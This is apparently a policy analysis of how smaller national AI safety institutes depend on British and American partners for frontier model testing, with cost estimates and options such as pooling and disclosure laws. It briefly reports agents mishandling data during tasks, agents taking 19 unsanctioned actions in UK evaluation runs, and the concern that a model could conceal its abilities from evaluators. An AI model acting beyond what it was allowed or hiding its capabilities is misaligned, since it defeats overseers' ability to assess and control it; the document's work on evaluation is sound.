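The American and British institutes have tested closed models together since 2024, when they examined one from Anthropic. Their memorandum of April 2024 provides for close collaboration. CSIS reported that by the time the Network launched, Britain also had partnerships on AI safety with Canada and France, and that the EU and Japan had indicated that their institutes would cooperate. These early statements of intent are weak evidence of what any of these institutes now receives.

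Canada has a C$1 million alignment research partnership with the British institute. At an assumed C$200,000 per person per year, that would pay one researcher for five years. The research may eventually make models safer, and it brings Canadian scientists into contact with a much larger team. But an official in Ottawa who has to judge a new model next week would need something else from the British, such as an early warning or test results.

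Australia's memorandum with Britain covers information on emerging capabilities. US experts have helped the South Korean institute on a more sensitive subject by taking part in its January 2026 workshop on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A small institute can learn a good deal from such visits, particularly about which questions to ask, even if the visitors cannot share their own test results.

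Smaller institutes can also work without a larger partner. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, using 12 tasks in areas such as customer service. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) reported in January that the institutes had finished. According to Singapore AISI, agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data. A developer that reports only how many tasks its agent completes would miss these failures, so other institutes have good reason to ask how the agent handled the data. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often the failures happen in practice.

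### What free software saves

Much of the third exercise ran on software that anyone can download. Unlike access to a model, such software remains useful after a partner loses interest. The fraud tests used Singapore's Moonshot. The hacking tests used the British institute's Inspect, which passes tasks to a model, lets it use tools and records each step. They also used a British statistical package, HiBayES, and US CAISI's version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The US did not take part, but the others could use its code because it was public.

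If two engineers would need six months to write something like Inspect, an institute with ten testers would save a tenth of its testers' annual work by downloading it. It would also benefit when users elsewhere found faults. Sharing the software also makes results easier to compare, because two institutes can run a task with the same tools and limits.

Such a test has fairly low computing costs. Ten attempts at each of the 119 hacking exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 3 billion tokens per model. At the rates that the British institute reported for long runs in July 2026, this would cost at most about $2,500 with Claude Opus 4.6 and less than $40 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

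The staff time is harder to avoid. Two agents attempting 156 tasks produce 312 records to grade in each language. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one person 52 hours. An AI judge could be much faster, but at the average rates in the third exercise, its grades would differ from a human's on roughly 70 to 90 of the records. To find those cases reliably, the institute would have to read most of the records itself.

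Translation takes time too. In the third exercise, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, and the tool then failed. Someone has to find such faults before the test and check for others afterwards, or the institute will record the tool's failure as a weakness of the model. Free software also doesn't give an institute access to an unreleased model or to a biologist who can judge its answers.

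### Do partners pass on confidential results?

Institutes can easily share results for an open-weight model, since they do not need the developer's permission to test it. Results from pre-release tests of closed models are harder to share. The larger institute may have promised the developer confidentiality, and the results may be classified, since US CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The institute would then normally need consent from the developer, its own security authorities or both before sharing the results abroad.

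Canada and Australia have an advantage in getting secret information from larger partners because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US, the UK and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France are not members and have to rely on other arrangements. But a secret report that reaches a government may go to its intelligence service instead of the institute, which may have few people with clearance to read it.

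It is unclear how often Britain or the United States shares confidential results or developers' documents with the smaller institutes, or on what terms. The Seoul Statement's phrase "relevant information" is too vague to settle this. The joint exercises show that members are willing to exchange test questions, records of agents' actions and grades, but the exercises mostly covered models that were already public. The clearest case of shared access to closed models was between the American and British institutes, which each had their own agreements with the developers. The American restrictions in 2026 showed that even Britain could lose access for a time, and with it results that it could otherwise pass on.

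A partner could share its conclusion without the evidence. For example, if the British institute found that an unreleased model could break into the control systems of power stations, and told the Japanese government in confidence, officials in Tokyo could warn the power companies. But they could not check the finding or publish it, and they might not be able to mention it to the developer, which would make it hard to ask useful questions.

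Public reports also leave things out. The Canadian institute's paper argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as test sets on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks, as UK AISI explains. Another institute would need much of this material to repeat the most important tests.

### Is a partner's published finding enough?

There is a good case that smaller institutes can usually rely on a larger partner's test results instead of repeating the tests. The British institute's technical team is much larger than the Japanese institute's whole staff, and a weaker team that repeated the British tests could easily get a worse answer. Developers also have limited time. Some told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, so they might not welcome six more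 requests for the same test. CSIS argued that the Network should save its members money by avoiding duplicated research. A government institute's report is also better evidence than the developer's own, because the institute has no model to sell.

The objection to relying on a partner is that a government that cannot check the partner's findings has only replaced trust in the developer with trust in the partner. Partners have their own interests. US CAISI, for example, must oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation, even if its evidence might support such rules. Partners also choose what to test, and may overlook local concerns such as Korean scams or French hospitals. Adan and colleagues therefore count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators are free from undue influence by either the developer or the organisations that provide the testing infrastructure.

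Partners also make ordinary mistakes. In its summary of the third exercise, UK AISI wrote that a higher temperature made one of the two hacking models, Model F, less accurate and hardly affected the other, Model E. In the full report by Seah and colleagues, it was Model E that became less accurate and Model F that barely changed. Nothing important depended on this error, but an official who read only the summary would have repeated it, and a similar slip in a report on a dangerous model could matter a great deal.

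A second opinion is more useful when the partner worked separately from the developer. Suppose a developer overlooks one dangerous ability in five. If its partner in government also overlooks one in five, but for unrelated reasons, the two together will miss only one in 25. If the partner borrows the developer's tests and misses the same abilities, they will still miss one in five. A government that reads only the two conclusions cannot tell these situations apart. Institutes that share software face the same problem, because a fault in the scoring could give all of them the same wrong number, which would look like confirmation. Japan and Australia reduced this risk in the second exercise by running some of the tests in slightly different computing environments.

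The objection is weaker when a partner shares its evidence, because checking some of it takes much less work than repeating the test. Suppose the British institute gave the Canadian one 50 randomly chosen records from a test. If the British had graded 5 percent of the records wrongly, there would be about a 92 percent chance that the sample contained at least one mistake. At half an hour per record, a competent grader could read all 50 in 25 hours, and the Canadian team already practised this kind of work in the third exercise. This check would catch grading errors but not poor elicitation. To detect that, someone would have to run the model again with different tools or a larger budget.

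## Would growing, specialising or pooling make them less dependent?

Growing, specialising and pooling would each let the smaller institutes do more of their own testing, but none would guarantee access to a closed model before its release. An institute can rely less on a partner's engineers by hiring its own, but it would still need the developer's permission. Other proposals are to pay outside evaluators or to pass laws that compel developers to give access. Some writers say smaller countries should instead focus on using AI safely and defending against its misuse.

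### Growth

Japan's government has made the clearest commitment to growth, with a plan to double its institute's staff of about 30. This could more than double the number of models the institute can test, because much of the work stays the same however many it tests. An institute has to build its tests, keep them difficult enough for new models and maintain secure computers whether it tests one model a year or twenty. Elicitation, running the tests and grading the results take more work as the number of models rises.

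Suppose an institute wants to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and misbehaviour by agents. If each area needs two full-time people to maintain its tests, the institute needs eight people for maintenance alone. Testing each model would take another 144 working days, assuming 36 per area, which is roughly what a second model would take in a cyber test. If the institute borrowed its tests from a partner, two people might be enough to maintain them.

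| Testers | Models a year with its own tests | Models a year with borrowed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 20 | 18 | 27 |
| 40 | 48 | 58 |

These numbers are based on 220 working days per tester and are only illustrative, since biological tests probably take longer. With its own tests, an institute that grew from 10 to 20 testers could assess six times as many models. An institute that doubled its staff from 30 to 60 would achieve this gain if about ten of the existing staff and ten of the new ones were testers. With borrowed tests, the same growth would slightly more than double the number of models assessed. Borrowing would quadruple the number an institute with ten testers could assess without any hiring, but the institute would still depend on the lender's choice of tests.

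Money may not be the main obstacle in Japan. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, puts the Japanese institute's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 at $56 million and argues that the institute struggles to spend it well. He blames leaders who also work as company executives, heavy reporting requirements for payments and partnerships, and recruitment through ordinary government channels. Koskinen wants the institute to fund groups like his, and he describes his figures as an interested party's estimates. The $56 million is more than twenty times the supplement for fiscal 2024, so it may cover more than the institute's own work.

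If the figure is roughly right, the institute could easily afford more staff. Koskinen estimates that a mid-career researcher in Japan costs about $60,000 a year to employ, so thirty more would cost $1.8 million. People who can test frontier models would probably cost much more. But the British institute has attracted top technical staff while paying less than the private sector, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A government that can't match industry salaries may still be able to offer interesting work and faster hiring.

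South Korea's spending on AI development also suggests that larger institute budgets are possible. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier model, including 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia chips. If the government reserved 1 percent of those chips for evaluation, its institute would have 100.

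Growth does much less to secure access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that even the British institute can no longer take access for granted. But skilled staff can help earn developers' goodwill. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the British institute built trust with companies partly by recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading developers. Larger teams could also test more open-weight models, which they can do without developers' goodwill.

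### Specialising

Each institute could instead take one subject and rely on the others for the rest. *AI Safety Institutes* suggested in 2024 that countries might divide the work by geography or theme. *Safer together*, also on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of some institutes concentrating on incident response and others on technical evaluations. Liu (2026) makes a similar political case in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, arguing that middle powers (here, influential countries other than the United States and China) can gain more from partnerships built on complementary strengths than from pursuing independence.

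On the assumptions above, an institute with ten testers that covered only one area would need two of them to maintain its tests. The other eight could test about 48 models a year. They would also gain experience faster than a team that moved between hacking, chemistry and fraud.

Language is the easiest specialism to justify, because a larger partner is unlikely to do the work well. The Network's tests of agents included Telugu and Hindi, but Adan and colleagues note that the Network had no Indian member to help. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing models for Indian users. The Indian government announced an institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026. The article also calls for independent testing for the armed forces, which might otherwise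 have to rely on the company selling them a system.

Specialising in a sector could be just as useful. An institute that knew its country's banks could test whether an agent can get past their particular identity checks, and the banks could supply realistic examples and fix the faults the institute found.

Dependence matters most, however, when a new closed model may be able to attack infrastructure or help someone make a weapon, and ministers need an answer within days. If the smaller institutes specialise in languages and local fraud, they will still have to ask London or Washington about these risks. Secrecy and clearance requirements also make these the hardest areas to give to a small institute.

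A specialised institute can also remain dependent within its own subject. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over content, such as the tasks and languages, from authority over the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. Among the African evaluation projects they studied, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from how they define independence. They recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

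Overlapping specialisms would make the loss of a partner less damaging. Suppose six institutes divide up six areas. If each covers one, all six lose an area when one institute closes or stops sharing its results. If each covers two, every area can have two institutes, which can also check each other's findings. Each institute would need four people to maintain the tests for two areas. Covering all six areas alone would take twelve, but each institute has only ten testers.

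### A shared testing body

The idea of a shared institution gained support after the American restrictions in June 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The 22 signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories called for compulsory testing before release and for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation capabilities. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification.

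*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission signed the call. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger action.

Similar ideas had circulated before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed building on the Network's cooperation to create an international AI agency, with safeguards similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. In June 2026, people from government-associated AI policy organisations met in Ottawa, days after Washington restricted two Anthropic models. Some wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power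 coalition to set safety guardrails*.

The financial case for pooling is strong. Suppose six countries each lend five testers to a joint laboratory. A team of five could not maintain tests in the four areas used in the earlier example, but the combined thirty could assign eight people to maintenance and test about 33 models a year with the rest. At the Institute for Progress's US figure of $350,000 per person, the staff would cost $10.5 million a year, which is slightly less than the whole current budget of US CAISI. Each country's share would be $1.75 million.

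Members of a shared laboratory would have to agree how to divide its costs and testing time. Equal contributions would be simple but harder on smaller economies, while a country that paid more would probably expect the laboratory to test its preferred models first. They could guarantee each member a few weeks of testing a year and decide the rest of the programme jointly.

#### Secrecy and liability

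A joint laboratory would need to protect developers' trade secrets and its members' national security information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. A laboratory with six member governments would need similar rules, and its most cautious member might block the release of an important finding.

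One secure site could still be safer than six national ones, because there would be fewer copies of a model or of dangerous test questions to protect. Members would also have more reason to trust the results, because a few of each government's own experts would have seen the full evidence, even if it had to stay in the laboratory.

Liability is harder to settle because tests can harm people outside the laboratory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. If a joint laboratory in Singapore tested an American model and the agent broke into an Australian hospital's computers, the hospital might blame the laboratory, its host government or the developer. If the members gave the laboratory legal immunity,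 they would need a compensation fund for victims. They would have to agree separately on who would compensate the developer if the laboratory leaked the model.

#### Would developers cooperate?

Developers have some reason to prefer one joint laboratory to six separate institutes. CSIS warned in 2024 that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often too expensive. At the Ottawa meeting, an advocate who had recently visited California said that a number of people working on frontier models wanted middle powers to act. This account is second-hand, and the executives at those companies may disagree with their employees.

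Even if institutes pooled their resources, their access to models would be doubtful. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warned in 2023 that an international safety research project might struggle to get adequate access. It also questioned whether such a project should draw safety researchers away from the leading developers. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies plan to create their own standards authority, modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. They may prefer to answer to a body they helped design. Even if they were willing to share a model abroad, the US government could stop them.

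Governments may not get as far as building a laboratory. In March, Chatham House (2026) described global coordination as "close to impossible" under current conditions and advised governments to prepare to act after a crisis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) called the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was somewhat more hopeful. It suggested that the leaders' call might show that middle powers were developing ways to coordinate, and said Britain should help. Britain had already said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, Reuters reported.

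The smaller institutes could begin by testing open-weight models together, which requires neither a treaty nor a developer's consent. They could also pool only part of their work. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of engagement between the EU's AI Office and the British institute: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Using the same levels, the smaller institutes could build cyber tests together, coordinate which models each one tests, tell each other about incidents and keep classified work separate.

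More ambitiously, democracies could build their own models together. Uppsala University (2026) argues that a partnership would guarantee its members access to these models and influence over how they are trained. But the public money for South Korea's project alone would pay the joint laboratory's staff for more than 300 years. Governments would also learn nothing from a shared model about the American and Chinese models that their citizens continued to use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China across the whole AI industry and should not seek self-sufficiency.

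### Hiring outside evaluators

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build a domestic industry of AI evaluators. The institute would help define the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service would certify firms that met them. A smaller country could extend a small team by using certified firms, national laboratories and universities. Australia did something like this for the joint exercise published in February 2025. It drew on its national science agency and on researchers from the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

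A full assessment in the four areas would cost roughly $230,000 (144 days at about $1,600 a day), before the contractor's profit and the cost of running the model. An institute that needed only one or two such assessments a year would not have to employ a complete team. It would still need a few experienced evaluators of its own to choose the question, write the contract and recognise poor elicitation.

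Suitable contractors may be hard to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluations, in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. If several governments tried to hire them in the week of a major release, most of those governments would have to wait. Conventional security auditing is a much more mature industry, so an institute could hire an ordinary security firm to set up an isolated network or check whether an attack worked, and save its own specialists for elicitation.

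Conflicts of interest are a greater problem. A firm that tests a model for a government may later want a contract from the developer, which gives it a reason to soften its findings even if the developer never asks it to. Adan and colleagues describe research on how dependence on industry's infrastructure can discourage researchers from publishing findings that might lose them future access. Universities can face the same conflict, because many rely on free computing credits from AI companies. One African benchmark in Adan and colleagues' study depended on five separate short-term sources of computing.

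An institute can reduce contractors' conflicts of interest by paying for the work itself, requiring them to declare their income from developers and keeping the right to publish. It can also have its own staff regrade a random sample of the results. If the only qualified firm earns most of its income from developers, the institute may do better to hire a less experienced one and allow it more time.

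For weapons tests, a national laboratory is usually a better choice than a private firm, since some of its staff may already have security clearances. University researchers often need to publish, which is difficult if their results are secret. But a Japanese or South Korean clearance does not guarantee access to an American model. The US controls in June would have excluded a Japanese government chemist as well as a Japanese contractor.

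### A legal duty to disclose or give access

A law could make evaluation an obligation for developers instead of something they consent to. Schwab and colleagues mapped AI rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that as of 30 July 2026 only the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. South Korea requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but the study treats risk assessment and evaluation as separate areas. Of the provisions examined, 22 percent were in binding law, and almost every body that evaluated AI lacked the power to act on its findings. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement.

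Whether a small institute could use what a law gave it depends on what the law required of developers. Suppose they had to send it 20 risk assessments a year. If reading and questioning each one took ten days, one person could do the work in 200 days. If developers also had to provide 20 models for testing, the institute would need 2,880 days of work, or about 13 full-time testers, plus staff to maintain the tests. An institute with ten testers would leave many of the models untested.

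A disclosure that nobody reads straight away can still be useful. If a developer's agent later broke into a government website, investigators could compare the incident with what the company had promised, and a court could penalise a false statement. But if ministers announce that they now receive every developer's risk assessment, the public may wrongly assume that someone has checked them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that even legally required testing would not be enough if a model could conceal its abilities from evaluators.

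The strongest objection is that a small country could not enforce such a law against an American company. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that even the EU could enforce burdensome rules, because developers would ask the US administration for help and use their own economic leverage. A country with a smaller market has less to threaten them with. At the Ottawa meeting, one policy adviser predicted that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development.

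This objection is weaker for disclosure than for access before release. Suppose a developer earns $200 million a year in a country. It would probably spend $1 million on a report to stay in that market. But if a rule requiring access before release delayed each launch by 30 days, it could put up to about $16 million of revenue at risk, and the company might launch there later than elsewhere. It would also worry that other countries would copy the rule.

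Schwab and colleagues discuss a related argument, that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. This limits how much foreign laws influence the way companies build models, but it helps a small country that mainly wants the documents, because the developer can supply them without changing its product. The country could require a copy of any risk assessment the developer had already sent to the EU's AI Office. This would cost the developer very little, although the US government might still object.

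### Leaving frontier models to others

Leicht argues that middle powers can't realistically influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that their safety advocates should focus on deployment and resilience. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments are underprepared. He is addressing advocates rather than institutes, and he doesn't ask governments to stop testing models. But a similar argument applies to an institute with ten testers, whose work on a frontier model may not change the model or add much to what British testers have found.

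Such an institute could instead advise hospitals on adopting AI, help banks prevent local scams and contribute to technical standards. On the earlier assumptions, one person could assess about one and a half frontier models in a working year, while the same person might write a guide that helped hundreds of hospitals avoid a common mistake. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly prioritises adoption and proposes that Britain and Canada work together on putting AI to practical use.

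Standards could also affect frontier developers indirectly. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the Network seek agreement on some safety practices, particularly developers' safety frameworks. A small institute can contribute to this without testing every new model. However, IAPS reports a criticism that the institutes may duplicate existing standards bodies, and giving up testing would make the duplication worse.

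Defensive work also depends on knowing what the models can do. An electricity company deciding whether to replace an old control system needs to know whether current models can break into it. Published British results may be enough for some decisions, but they may not cover that kind of equipment. The article on India's institute adds that a country with no testers of its own may have to accept standards written elsewhere without knowing whether they suit its needs.

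An institute could keep a few evaluators working on open-weight models and on AI systems already used in its country. For example, they could copy a hospital's appointment system onto an isolated network and test whether an agent reveals another patient's records. This would help the hospital and keep the evaluators in practice. If a developer later offered access to a frontier model, the institute would already have people who could test it.

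The difficulty is protecting technical staff's time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that even the British institute must avoid overstretching its technical staff, and they advise it against leading the government's adoption of AI. If an institute with ten testers agreed to help every ministry with its chatbots, it could soon have no testers free for other work.
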